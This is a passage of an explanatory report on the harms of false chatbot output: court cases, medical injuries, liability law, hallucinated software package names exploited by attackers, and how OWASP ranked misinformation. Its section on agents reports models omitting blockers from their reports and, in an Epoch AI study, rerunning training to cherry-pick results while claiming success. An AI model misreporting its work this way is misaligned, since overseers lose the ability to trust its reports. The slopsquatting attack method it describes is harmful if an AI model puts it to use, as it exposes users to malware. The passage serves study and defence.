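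Bot Mutiny describes a British case in which a police officer deliberately sought slanted text. The officer gave Microsoft's Copilot a transcript of interviews with a mother and asked for a victim statement that would make a judge weep and bring "the highest sentence". The Court of Appeal said that no officer should ever prepare a statement this way, but it dismissed the offender's attempt to challenge a four-year sentence. Nobody has shown that the officer's misconduct lengthened the sentence.

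In 2025 Deloitte delivered a report costing about A$440,000 to the Australian government on the computer system that penalizes jobseekers who don't meet their obligations. The report cited academic works that didn't exist and contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte's reviewers and the department missed these errors, which Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, found after publication. Deloitte issued a corrected version, disclosed that it had used GPT-4o, and agreed in October 2025 to repay the last instalment of its fee. The department said that the recommendations hadn't changed. The refund is good evidence that the department received poor work, but it doesn't show that any jobseeker was harmed.

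### Medical advice

The clearest published case of injury is a bromide poisoning that doctors in Seattle described in 2025 in *Annals of Internal Medicine: Clinical Cases*. A 60-year-old man wanted to remove chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he replaced table salt with sodium bromide, which he bought online, and used it for three months. He arrived at a hospital convinced that his neighbor was poisoning him, developed hallucinations, and stayed for three weeks.

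The doctors never saw the man's conversation. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride, its answer included bromide, without a specific health warning or a question about the purpose. Bromide can replace chloride in some uses, such as cleaning, so the man may have received an answer with no false statements. It was dangerous because he wanted something to eat. A question about what the replacement was for or a conversation with a pharmacist would probably have prevented the injury.

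A Swiss case report from 2024 describes a man who developed double vision after a heart procedure, relied on ChatGPT's assessment and put off seeking care. This delayed the diagnosis of a transient ischemic attack, a brief interruption of the blood supply to the brain that often warns of a stroke.

Two case reports can't show how common such injuries are. A case reaches the literature only if the patient mentions the chatbot, the doctor thinks it played a part and someone writes it up. The reports also leave out people whom a chatbot prompted to see a doctor in time, so they can't show whether chatbots do more harm than good.

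Investigations of search summaries have found dangerous errors but have not documented injuries. The *Guardian* reported in January 2026 that Google's AI Overviews had advised people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods. Specialists called this the opposite of the right advice, because these patients often struggle to take in enough calories. Google later removed some summaries about liver tests that the newspaper had also criticized. The larger study by Agnoli and colleagues also found overviews that made claims physicians had said to avoid. Neither investigation followed the people who read the summaries.

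Several families have sued OpenAI over suicides, beginning with the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine in August 2025. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged suicidal users or gave them information about methods. Most of these allegations don't depend on whether ChatGPT's statements were false.

### Customers and people named in answers

Jake Moffatt visited Air Canada's website in November 2022 after his grandmother died. The site's chatbot told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. The answer linked to a page with the airline's actual policy, which didn't allow applications after travel. Moffatt bought full-price tickets, and Air Canada refused to refund the difference.

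Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told Jake Moffatt that he could claim a bereavement fare after travelling, and linked to a page that said otherwise. When he sought the refund, the airline argued that he could have followed the link. It also suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal called a remarkable argument. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the tribunal held the airline responsible for everything on its website, and found no reason why a customer should know that one part was accurate and another wasn't. It awarded Moffatt about C$812, including interest and fees. Air Canada was in the best position to prevent the loss, since it could have tested the chatbot's answers against its own policy.

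The ruling is about one customer's fare, although OWASP writes that the answers from Air Canada's chatbot led to "operational disruptions". The chatbot may not have been a language model. Moffatt used it weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how it worked. The decision doesn't bind other courts, but it still matters for language models because the tribunal's reasoning doesn't depend on the technology.

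People named in false answers have had less success. The table gives the position at the end of 2025 in five disputes.

| Dispute | What the system stated | Position at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| *Walters v. OpenAI* | A radio host stood accused of embezzlement | Judgment for OpenAI, May 2025 |
| *Battle v. Microsoft* | An aerospace educator was a convicted criminal with a similar name | Sent to arbitration, October 2024 |
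| *Starbuck v. Meta* | An activist took part in the 2021 riot at the US Capitol | Settled, August 2025 |
| *Wolf River Electric v. Google* | Minnesota's attorney general was suing a solar company | Undecided |
| *Campact v. xAI* | A German campaign group received public money | Preliminary injunction against xAI, September 2025 |

In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarize a real lawsuit and got an invented accusation against Mark Walters, whom the lawsuit didn't mention. The journalist soon established that the accusation was false and never published it. The Georgia judge ruled against Walters for several reasons. The journalist had been warned that ChatGPT could make mistakes, so a reasonable reader in that position wouldn't have taken the answer as fact. Walters also hadn't shown that OpenAI was negligent, and he had suffered no damage.

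The court's point about warnings is the weakest part of its decision as a general rule, because many readers believe chatbots despite the warnings. The lack of damage is harder to dispute, because the only person known to have read the accusation didn't believe it.

Wolf River Electric has a stronger claim of financial harm. It says that customers cancelled contracts after reading Google's false summary, and it seeks more than $100 million. This is still an allegation, but proving it would show that a false statement led to a financial loss. Meta's settlement with Starbuck doesn't prove such a link, because a company may settle to avoid the cost and publicity of a trial.

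### Invented software packages

Programmers build much of their software from packages, ready-made pieces of code that they download from public registries such as PyPI (for Python) and npm (for JavaScript). Anyone can publish a package there under a name that isn't taken. If a model recommends a package that doesn't exist, the installation fails and the programmer loses a few minutes. But an attacker can exploit the mistake by publishing malicious code under the invented name, a practice known as slopsquatting.

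Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2025), in *We Have a Package for You!*, measured how often models recommend packages that don't exist, which attackers can exploit. They generated 576,000 pieces of Python and JavaScript code with 16 models. On average, at least 5.2% of the packages recommended by commercial models and 21.7% of those recommended by open-source models didn't exist. The models invented 205,474 different package names.

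Some reports give a single figure for the study, such as the 19.7% (440,445 references) in a Slashdot summary. This is so close to the open-source average that commercial models can have made only about an eighth of the recommendations. The figure therefore mostly reflects the open-source models of 2024.

An attacker needs to know which package names a model will invent. *The Package Your Agent Hallucinated Now Exists* (2026) reports that 43% of invented names came back in all ten repetitions of the prompts that had produced them. Comparing a model's answers fails to detect these consistent errors, which are also the most useful ones to an attacker.

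In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) put the same questions to five newer models in April 2026, among them Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they mentioned didn't exist. That is about the level of the commercial models of 2024, so the best models had not clearly improved in two years, though DeepSeek's open model had caught up with the others. The five models had 104 invented names in common. An attacker who registered one of these could reach users of several companies' models. Churilov estimates that a comparable search for names would cost about $1,160.

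In November 2026 Churilov checked what had happened to the 2,282 package names the models had invented. Within about six months, 25 of them (1.1%) had been registered. One had carried malware until npm removed it, one was an empty package, and one was a harmless reservation. Churilov didn't inspect the code in the other 22. If each invented name were equally likely to come up, and only the known malicious one counted, about one package recommendation in 50,000 would have pointed to malware. The true risk could be higher if some of the 22 uninspected packages were malicious, or lower because npm had removed the known malicious one.

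The study also includes an accidental test of whether publishing invented names leads attackers to register them. Churilov sent PyPI and the security company Socket a list of the names that all the models had invented. The list became public by mistake the next day and stayed public for six months. In the main comparison, nobody registered any of 87 names on the list, while someone registered two of 101 similar names that had never been public. But few people seem to have seen the list, and the comparison could have detected only a large effect.

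The models also suggested at least 23 package names that had hosted malware. The attackers may have been counting on human typing errors rather than exploiting hallucinations, and the models may have learned the names from text about those packages.

Other evidence shows that people will install packages under names that models tend to invent. *What is Slopsquatting?*, an article by Durnas for the security company Aikido, describes an experiment by Bar Lanyado of Lasso Security. Models kept recommending a nonexistent Python package called "huggingface-cli", so Lanyado published an empty package under that name. It got more than 30,000 downloads in three months, and Alibaba had copied the faulty installation command into the instructions for one of its public projects.

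Durnas's best candidate for a real attack is "unused-imports", a malicious npm package whose name resembles a shortened form of a legitimate package's name. It was still getting 233 downloads a week in early February. Durnas suspects slopsquatting but says Aikido can't prove what the attacker intended. Some of the downloads may have come from outdated documentation or older projects.

Researchers have shown nearly every step of this attack separately. Models invent predictable package names, people and programs install packages under such names, and at least one package with an invented name later contained malware. But neither Churilov nor Durnas identifies a victim who installed malware because a model had recommended it, so the damage remains plausible but unproven.

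A programmer can stop this attack by checking who published a package and when. Checking only that the package exists does not help, as Spracklen and colleagues point out, because the attacker has already created it. Registries can also block names before anyone misuses them. PyPI told Churilov that its rules allowed registration of 41 names on the disclosed list, fewer than half of the list's PyPI names.

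### Agents

Agents can act on false output before a person has checked it. In January 2026 the Aikido researcher Charlie Eriksen noticed an unregistered npm package name, "react-codeshift", in a set of instructions for coding agents. Durnas thinks a model wrote the instructions and merged the names of two real packages, jscodeshift and react-codemod. People had copied the instructions into 237 projects, and someone had translated them into Japanese. Eriksen registered the name before an attacker could, and then saw a couple of downloads a day, apparently from agents following the instructions.

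Other researchers have since staged such attacks as demonstrations. Kovacs (2026), in *'HalluSquatting' Turns AI Hallucinations Into Botnet Delivery Mechanism*, describes one in which popular AI assistants ran an attacker's code because of names they had hallucinated. In a test described in TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code*, agents installed packages that company documentation mentioned but nobody had claimed. The documentation was at fault, and the agents made things worse by acting on it without checking.

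An agent can also mislead its user about its own work. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol in November 2026, and both scored about the same as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most of OpenAI's alignment tests. But according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, they more often failed in two tests to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) calls this "blocker deception". Added instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduce these omissions.

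Suppose an agent has to add up a company's spending for the year and can't open the file for March. If it reports a total for the other eleven months without mentioning the gap, the manager will get the wrong answer even if every figure the agent read was correct. Only the agent encountered the problem, and checking its arithmetic won't reveal it. Someone would have to go back to the original files to notice.

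*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a more elaborate form of misreporting. Owen and Bye's research organization, Epoch AI, asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a new training method for language models and gave each model 3,000 hours of computing time on specialized chips. Epoch AI then compared the results with a published method that neither model had seen. Sol achieved 15% of that method's gain, after an adjustment for slower training, and Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

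Both models nevertheless reported success. They repeated nearly identical training runs so that chance alone would make some results look good, then reported the good ones. Records of their reasoning show that both recognized this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. Sol didn't mention its own reruns. Both also presented their methods as newer than they were.

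The models' write-ups were misleading because they left things out, as GPT-4o's case for conspiracy theories did, but Owen and Bye note that the write-ups weren't directly untrue. They don't claim to know whether the models were cheating intentionally or were confused. The researchers had to check every result, which cancelled part of the benefit of using an agent. Because they checked, nobody relied on the false success, and the only harm was lost time.

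### Who has been held liable

Courts have mostly held responsible the person or company that passed the falsehood on, using rules much older than chatbots. A lawyer who signs a brief in an American federal court certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry into the law, so Castel didn't need a new rule about AI to sanction the lawyers in *Mata*. Air Canada lost under the law of negligent misrepresentation, which requires a business to take reasonable care that what it tells customers is accurate. Deloitte repaid part of its fee without a court ruling.

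These parties were also well placed to prevent the harm. A lawyer can look up a case in minutes, and an airline knows its own fares. The developer of a general chatbot can't check each answer this way, and usually warns users that answers may be wrong. Such warnings helped OpenAI in *Walters*. Air Canada's chatbot gave Moffatt no comparable reason to doubt its answer.

The injunction in *Campact* shows that a developer can also be responsible. The Hamburg court treated a false statement by xAI's chatbot Grok, which posts publicly under its own account on the social network X, as xAI's own. The court issued a preliminary order to stop repeating the claim but did not award damages.

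The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive will make some claims against developers easier. It explicitly treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Member states must write it into national law by that date. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult.

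The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, and some damage to property and data. It doesn't cover purely financial loss or damage to reputation. A European who was harmed like the man with bromide poisoning might have a claim, but a traveller who overpaid for a ticket or a company that lost customers would not. A business that installed a malicious package couldn't claim either, because the directive only allows claims by individuals and excludes data used for professional purposes. These claimants have to rely on national law, and in 2025 the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal that would have helped some of them.

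It is uncertain whether a false answer counts as a defect, even when it causes physical injury. The directive's preamble states that information is not a product. In 2021, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case against the Austrian newspaper *Krone*, whose health column had recommended leaving grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A reader had a painful reaction, but the court held that the bad advice didn't make the newspaper a defective product. A chatbot developer could argue that its false answers are information too. An injured user could reply that the defect is in the software, for example because it gives advice about what to eat without asking basic questions or adding a warning.

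An American judge drew a similar line in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, in which a mother sued the makers of a chatbot app after her son's suicide. In May 2025 the judge allowed her product liability claims to proceed to the extent that they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas expressed in its conversations. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before a trial could test that distinction. The distinction will be hard to apply to a hallucination, because the harmful words are information, but the model's tendency to produce them comes from how the developer built and trained it.

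## Whether misinformation is a security risk

Security specialists disagree about whether a chatbot's false answer is a security problem. OWASP treats it as one, as it does a leak of customer data, while many AI companies treat it as a quality or safety problem for a team other than security to handle. Judges have had a similar difficulty separating a harmful answer from the software that produced it.

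OWASP doesn't set out its reasoning step by step, but the case for putting misinformation on a security list has three premises:

1. Credible false output changes what people and programs do.
2. Attackers can exploit this.
3. The design of an application can limit the damage.

All three are true of at least some cases. The dispute is over whether they are enough to make false output a security risk.

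### Cases without an attacker

Security teams traditionally protect systems against attackers, but false output can change decisions without an attack. No attacker was involved when Jake Moffatt bought full-price tickets because of a chatbot's answer, or when lawyers filed briefs citing invented cases. An outdated manual can also change decisions, and people don't usually call that a security problem.

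Misinformation could still be a security risk without an attacker, because OWASP's list already includes accidents. Sensitive Information Disclosure, an entry hardly anyone wants to remove, has been second on the list for two editions. In the typical case, according to Infosecurity Magazine, users accidentally enter confidential data into a model, which later reveals it to others.

Common definitions of a vulnerability don't require an attacker. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study of how people report faults in AI systems, defines both "vulnerability" and "hazard" as a set of conditions that may lead to an incident. The only difference it gives is that security professionals use the first word and safety engineers use the second.

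A better version of the objection is that a false answer violates no security property. The three classic properties are confidentiality, integrity and availability. A leak violates confidentiality whether or not anyone intended it. A false answer comes closest to violating integrity, which usually means that nobody has altered data without permission. Air Canada's real refund policy remained intact on its website, so in this narrow sense the airline's data kept its integrity even though its customer lost money.

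### Ordinary behaviour and software flaws

Attackers can exploit false output without breaking into anything, for example by registering package names that models tend to invent. The objection to calling misinformation a security risk is that the model is working normally. It generates likely text, some of that text is false, and the developer has no specific flaw to repair.

Many AI companies take this view in their rules for outside researchers. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) studied 264 AI companies' policies on reporting vulnerabilities, some of which offer payment for valid reports. Only 48 companies mentioned AI-specific problems. The table shows how often their policies accepted or excluded some of these problems.

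| Type of problem | Accepted | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Access to other people's data | 9 | 0 |
| Actions without authorization | 8 | 0 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

Eight companies said they excluded problems because the problems had no demonstrable security impact, and seven said they did so because the model was behaving as expected. OpenAI said that such problems can't be "fixed directly". One of Google's reasons for excluding jailbreaks was that they affect only the user's own session. The jailbreak itself does, but a fake news report that the user then publishes has effects beyond that session.

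These policies are weak evidence about how dangerous hallucination is. Only seven of them mention it, and a company that pays for reports has good reason to exclude a fault that anyone can easily find. Piao and colleagues recommend that companies at least monitor these problems through separate safety channels, though they don't argue that companies should start accepting such reports. They also point out that nobody expects a spell-checker to refuse to correct the spelling in false statements, so people expect more of AI products than of earlier software.

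The objection is also too broad, because it would exclude prompt injection, which has topped every edition of OWASP's list. Kyriakos Lambros, who co-leads the list, argues in RockCyber's *Two witnesses disagree about prompt injection. Neither one is lying* (2026) that a model is working as designed when it follows an injected instruction, even though the text came from an untrustworthy source, and that there is no patch to ship.

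It makes more sense to look for the flaw in the application than in the model. Models sometimes invent package names in normal operation, but a coding tool that installs those packages without checking who published them has a flaw that its developer can fix.

### A category too broad to direct a defence

That coding tool shows that application design can limit the damage. What a developer should do about misinformation in general is much less clear. OWASP listed eight kinds of countermeasure in 2025, from retrieving documents to training users. A lookup in a legal database will catch an invented court case but not a health answer that exaggerates the doubt about a treatment, and misleading emphasis may get past every automated check. By contrast, the entry on Unbounded Consumption, which covers runaway use of a model, leads directly to controls such as spending caps. There is no clear point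 at which a tester could stop and certify an application as free of misinformation.

This is the most serious of the three objections. OWASP responded in 2026 by moving the defence from the model's answer to the system around it. According to Invicti, the new edition advises developers to "stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled" and to design the surrounding system so that nothing important breaks. For example, an agent without permission to issue refunds can't issue a mistaken one, whatever kind of error the model makes. This works well for software that acts on output, but it doesn't protect a patient who reads a false answer, because permission settings don't control what people believe.

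Misinformation therefore belongs on a security list most clearly when software acts on the output or when an attacker can predict the error. In other cases it is still a risk for the company that runs the application, but OWASP's 2025 term, "vulnerability", describes it poorly.

### Overlap with other entries

The cases of misinformation that best fit the idea of a security risk also tend to fall under other entries. Excessive Agency, ranked third in the 2026 list, covers damaging actions that follow from unexpected or manipulated output, whatever caused the model to misbehave. An agent that pays a refund because it misread a record falls under both categories. If the agent instead relied on a false record that someone planted in the company's document store, Data and Model Poisoning also applies, because according to Respan that entry now extends to data that an application retrieves.

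OWASP also publishes a separate Top 10 for Agentic Applications. According to Respan, the LLM list covers a model as a component of an application, while the agentic list applies once the model has tools and memory and affects other systems. OWASP acknowledges that many incidents fall on the border between the two and advises reading both lists. Still, having a separate list for agents makes it harder to use them as the main reason for ranking misinformation higher on the LLM list.

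### How the 2026 ranking combined votes and incidents

Steve Wilson told ReversingLabs, a software security company, that 2026 was the first year with enough incident data to influence the ranking. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (Lambros and Wilson, 2026) describes the method. Lambros and Wilson helped lead the list they were checking, but they are frank about the data's weaknesses and call the study exploratory rather than official.

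In the expert survey, about 29 practitioners scored 20 candidate risks for importance. Their scores largely determine the ranking, although OWASP says that hundreds of experts contributed to the edition.

For the other side, Lambros and Wilson collected 7,714 records, of which 6,639 had a usable label. Of the labelled records, 6,297 came from three public databases of software vulnerabilities, including the standard CVE catalogue. The other 342 came from AIAAIC, a database of harms and controversies involving AI. Three language models read each record and assigned it to one of the 20 risks or to none. A statistical model then adjusted the counts for the estimated error rate.

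Most of these records are incidents only in a loose sense. Longpre and colleagues define an incident as a real event that has led to harm, loss or a breach of policy. About 95% of the labelled records came from databases like CVE, where an entry usually records a flaw in a product, which may never have hurt anyone.

Lambros and Wilson put both signals on a common scale, measured in standard deviations from the average, and combined them:

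score = 0.75 × expert score + 0.25 × incident score

Suppose a risk is 0.5 standard deviations below average in the vote and 1.5 above average in the incident data. Its score is −0.375 + 0.375 = 0, which is average. A risk that the experts rate below average must therefore be three times as far above average in the incident data to get an average score.

The table shows the five risks on which the two rankings differed most, with 90% intervals in brackets.

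| Candidate risk | Expert rank | Incident rank | Place on the published list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 (1–2) | 12 (4–18) | 1 |
| Misinformation | 13 (9–16) | 2 (1–5) | 7 |
| False data planted in an agent's lasting memory | 4 (2–7) | 16 (6–20) | No separate entry |
| Attacks through the interface between models and tools | 7 (5–9) | 16 (6–20) | No separate entry |
| Weaponized use of language models | 17 (13–20) | 8 (3–15) | No separate entry |

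Lambros and Wilson call misinformation the widest disagreement between the two signals, and they put the probability that the signals really disagree about it at 99%. Memory poisoning has a slightly larger gap (12 places, against 11 for misinformation), but its incident rank is very uncertain.

Agreement between the two rankings was weak across all the risks that could be compared. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.20, with a 90% interval from −0.16 to 0.57. The rankings may therefore agree only by chance, or they may agree moderately.

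Misinformation ranked 13th in the vote but seventh on the published list, partly because the published list is shorter. OWASP dropped six of the 20 candidates and merged four others into broader entries, leaving ten.

The rise from ninth place in 2025 to seventh in 2026 also means less than it seems. Lambros and Wilson ran the combination 16,000 times to allow for uncertainty. Misinformation, Hidden Context Exposure, Vector and Embedding Weaknesses, and Improper Output Handling each reached the top five in fewer than one run in 20. Lambros and Wilson couldn't separate these four risks, so they don't put them in order. The published list ranks them seventh to tenth, with misinformation first, but on this evidence misinformation could as easily have come tenth.

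### Why the incident rank may be too high

Lambros and Wilson attribute misinformation's high incident rank mainly to the deepfakes and AI-generated disinformation in the AIAAIC records. Many deepfakes come from image or video generators rather than language models, and people usually make them on purpose. Deepfakes show that AI can do harm, but they are weak evidence of how often a company's chatbot misleads its customers.

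Databases built from news reports may also overrepresent misinformation. Piao and colleagues found that misinformation made up 15% of the incidents involving AI companies in a different database. They warn that this share may be inflated because misinformation is meant to attract attention and is politically prominent.

The labels are also less reliable for the AIAAIC records. Lambros and Wilson measured the classifier's accuracy by checking 323 labels by hand, but all of them came from the vulnerability databases. They had no such measurement for the AIAAIC records, so they started their model from the assumption that any share of correct labels, from none to all, was equally likely.

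The base classifier behind the incident ranking also never used the label "out of scope". It filed every record under some risk, although about 38% of the records in a hand-checked sample belonged under none. It put too many records into a few categories, including misinformation. Lambros and Wilson report that their corrections account for this and that the order of the risks stays the same. Their corrected ranking closely matches the hand-checked sample, with a correlation of 0.918, but one person labelled that whole sample.

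They also had four models relabel the sample separately, and none did better than the original classifier. This result is weaker support than it appears, because three of the four were the models that had labelled the full set of records. All four were also open models from 2024 and 2025, well behind the best models available when OWASP published the list.

Lambros attributes the low incident rank of prompt injection to undercounting in CVE, where an entry needs a specific flaw in a specific version of a product. (OWASP's explanation is that companies defend against prompt injection so well that few successful attacks become public.) An ordinary hallucination doesn't fit a CVE entry either. If Lambros is right, hallucinations should be rare in these databases, so the many records under misinformation are probably mostly something else.

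### Why the expert rank may be too low

OWASP's 2026 edition argues that the experts may have been thinking of a chatbot whose user can question a wrong answer, rather than an agent that acts on it without any check. Invicti concludes that even seventh place is probably too low.

Experts can also misjudge how common a risk is. Lambros and Wilson note that a vote can reflect what people have read recently and where last year's list placed each risk. Misinformation was near the bottom of the 2025 list, which may have kept it low in the new vote. Mend.io, another security company, suggests that practitioners are used to thinking about attackers and so underrate failures that don't involve one.

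These are good reasons to suspect that the experts underrated misinformation, but the incident data does little to confirm it. Mend.io says the record shows that the most expensive failures involve no attacker. However, Lambros and Wilson counted records and did not measure costs, and people deliberately produced much of the disinformation in their data. Invicti quotes a passage from OWASP's 2026 edition that likewise says the record shows wrong answers becoming wrong actions more often than the voters assumed, but a collection of deepfakes can't show that. Lambros and Wilson are more careful and write in their paper that the 99% figure measures disagreement, not how underrated the risk is.

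Better evidence would come from companies' records of what their agents did after a mistake and what the mistake cost. Public databases contain little of this, since a company has no reason to disclose a mistaken refund that it quietly reversed.

### Where a jailbroken falsehood belongs

Suppose a user jailbreaks a model to get a fake news report and then publishes it. Three of the 20 candidate risks could apply, or four if the report includes a fake video:

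| Candidate risk | Why it applies |
|---|---|
| Prompt injection | The user's input made the model behave in a way the developer didn't intend |
| Misinformation | The report is false and looks credible |
| Weaponized use of language models | The user set out to deceive people |
| Cross-modal safety bypass | The attack works through video, images or audio |

Weaponized use describes the case best, but OWASP left it off the published list. Among the published entries, prompt injection is the more consistent choice because OWASP classified the résumé with a hidden instruction by its cause, not by the misleading assessment that resulted. It is also more useful to the developer, who can work on the jailbreak but can't recall the report. If the model wrote the report without a jailbreak, as GPT-4o did when researchers told it to promote conspiracy theories, there is little reason to choose prompt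 injection. Misinformation is then the only published entry that clearly fits, though only by its wording.

Lambros and Wilson acknowledge that neither people nor models can reliably separate misinformation, weaponized use and cross-modal bypass. A deepfake video containing a political lie is all three, but each record gets only one label, and that label affects the ranking. OWASP folded cross-modal attacks into prompt injection, so labeling the video as cross-modal bypass adds to the prompt injection count. Labeling it as misinformation adds to the misinformation count, and labeling it as weaponized use adds to neither.

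The hand-checked sample shows how uncertain such labels are. A single reviewer labelled 1,200 records without seeing the models' votes and disagreed with the models' consensus on 75% of them. After seeing the votes, the reviewer still overrode the consensus on 553 records (46%). The reviewer must have switched to the models' label in roughly 350 cases, which suggests that many records had no obvious label. Nobody else labelled the sample, so how often two people would agree is unknown.

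How a problem is labeled can also determine who receives the report. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 systems for reporting faults in AI and found that their categories don't match. OpenAI has one form for vulnerabilities and another for safety incidents, and Google sends reports of prohibited content to a separate channel from most other attacks on its models. Someone who finds a jailbreak that produces false medical advice has to decide whether the problem is the jailbreak or the advice to know where to report it.

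## What reduces the risk

A developer can reduce the risk from false output at four points. The application can give the model better sources before it answers. The model can decline to answer or indicate that its answer is uncertain. Software can check the answer afterwards, and the company can control how people and programs use it.

OWASP's 2025 entry recommends eight measures: retrieval, fine-tuning, cross-checking with human oversight, automatic validation, telling users about the risks, secure coding, careful interface design and user training. The 2026 edition adds advice for software that acts on a model's output. The security testing company Citadelo (2026) describes two of these additions in its *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*. "Ground Claims Before Action" requires output to be based on authoritative, current sources before software acts on it. The "Claim-Check-Act Pattern" puts a check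 between making a claim and acting on it.

The 2025 entry doesn't rank its measures or estimate how much each one helps, and the evidence is much stronger for some than for others. In the table, "field" means products or institutions in ordinary use.

| Measure | Best evidence | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | Field and laboratory | Fewer errors, but many remain |
| Abstention | Laboratory | Far fewer wrong answers, somewhat fewer right ones |
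| Displays of uncertainty | Laboratory | Small or inconsistent effects |
| Checks that a reference exists | Field | Catch inventions but also flag real works |
| Human review | Field, mostly from its failures | Misses errors that a lookup would catch |
| Warnings | Laboratory | Some reduction in misplaced trust |
| User training | Little or none | Unknown |
| Limits on agents | Little or none | Unknown, though the reasoning is strong |
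| Refusal training | Tests of commercial models | Varies widely by developer and subject |
| Filters and account monitoring | Little or none | Unknown |

The table omits fine-tuning because the term can mean almost any further training, including the kind that made models warmer and less accurate. OWASP also suggests chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to work through intermediate steps. This can prevent reasoning errors, but it can't supply a fact the model never learned, such as a person's birthday.

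### Supplying sources

Retrieval clearly helps with facts that a model can't recall, as Google's search summaries showed on SimpleQA. It also appears to help with legal questions. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Dahl and colleagues in which public models hallucinated on 58% (GPT-4) to 88% (Llama 2) of questions about federal court cases. The specialist retrieval tools that Magesh and colleagues tested a year later hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%. The two teams asked different questions, so the gap only roughly indicates how much retrieval helped.

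*How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) looks more closely at the errors that remain. It tests eight systems, each combining one of four models with a search that matches either keywords or meaning. The systems answered 317 questions about the EU's data protection law (the GDPR) and Luxembourg's civil code. The table shows the share of answers with at least one unsupported or contradicted claim.

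| Model | GDPR, keywords | GDPR, meaning | Civil code, keywords | Civil code, meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.1% | 36.2% | 8.3% | 22.0% |
| GPT-4 | 30.9% | 20.1% | 15.5% | 9.5% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 20.1% | 21.5% | 41.1% | 13.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.5% | 48.3% | 45.8% | 32.1% |

GPT-5 did better with keyword search and GPT-4 with search by meaning, so a company has to test the combination of model and search method it plans to use. Most faulty answers contained only one faulty claim. With keyword search, only 1.5% of GPT-5's claims about the GDPR were faulty, but its answers averaged about 18 claims each, so one answer in five contained an error. All four models are well behind current ones, and the study included no system without retrieval.

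Retrieval can fail because the search finds the wrong document. Das and colleagues also used 142 questions that a legal expert had written separately, half of them on the GDPR. GPT-4 with meaning-based search made unsupported claims in 3 of its 71 GDPR answers, yet 13 answers contained a claim marked as contradicted. The study defines contradicted claims as a subset of unsupported ones, so the second count should not exceed the first. The two counts probably used different texts for comparison, such as the retrieved passages for one and the expert's answer for the other. If so, GPT-4 mostly stuck to the passages it received, but these were often the wrong ones for the question.

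A model can also accept a false premise in the question even when it has the right documents. One question asked how the GDPR requires companies to submit their assessments to a public registry, although the GDPR has no such requirement. Retrieval is less useful here because a law rarely lists the duties it doesn't impose, so no passage directly contradicts the premise. On the expert's GDPR questions, GPT-5 with keyword search made errors on 31% of the false-premise questions and 16% of the general questions. On the civil code questions, the two rates were almost the same.

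*Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* raises the concern that people without lawyers will suffer most from this, because they bring more mistaken premises. Das and colleagues' results don't settle whether they will. On the original 317 questions, GPT-5 with keyword search made fewer errors on the questions typical of citizens than on those typical of legal experts, while Llama with the same search made far more on the civil code. But the citizens' questions were short and clearly worded, and real ones often aren't.

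Retrieved sources may be false. *How to Manage Misinformation in Large Language Models* (Ferentinos, Tubiana and colleagues, 2026) describes the open web as a highly adversarial space, where state campaigns and commercial content farms try to influence what models present as fact. A closed collection of official documents avoids most of this, but it still needs updating, because an assistant that accurately quotes an outdated refund policy will mislead customers.

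### Declining and expressing doubt

OWASP's 2025 list doesn't mention abstention, which is strange because it works well in tests. Kalai and colleagues' method of answering twice removed about two thirds of GPT-5's wrong answers on SimpleQA, but it also removed some right ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong answer does, which most tests ignore.

Many developers would prefer to show an answer with some sign of how reliable it is. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, tested such signs with 5,151 people. Each participant saw a chatbot's answer about gardening, mathematics or medicine, either with an indicator of its confidence or sources or without one. The indicators slightly changed how accurate and trustworthy participants thought the chatbot was, but the effect disappeared after they learned whether the answer was right.

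The indicators' effect disappeared once people knew the right answer, but by then they no longer needed an indicator. A bigger limitation is that participants rated the answers without having to act on them. Participants were sceptical of medical answers whatever indicator accompanied them.

Warren and colleagues also interviewed eight users, who disagreed about what a confidence percentage meant. Some took it as the chance that the answer was right, others as the share of the answer that was right or as how closely the answer followed its source. One said that high confidence meant the chatbot had already double-checked the answer, so there was no need to check it again. The percentage is meant to prompt users to check answers, but this interpretation could lead them to check less.

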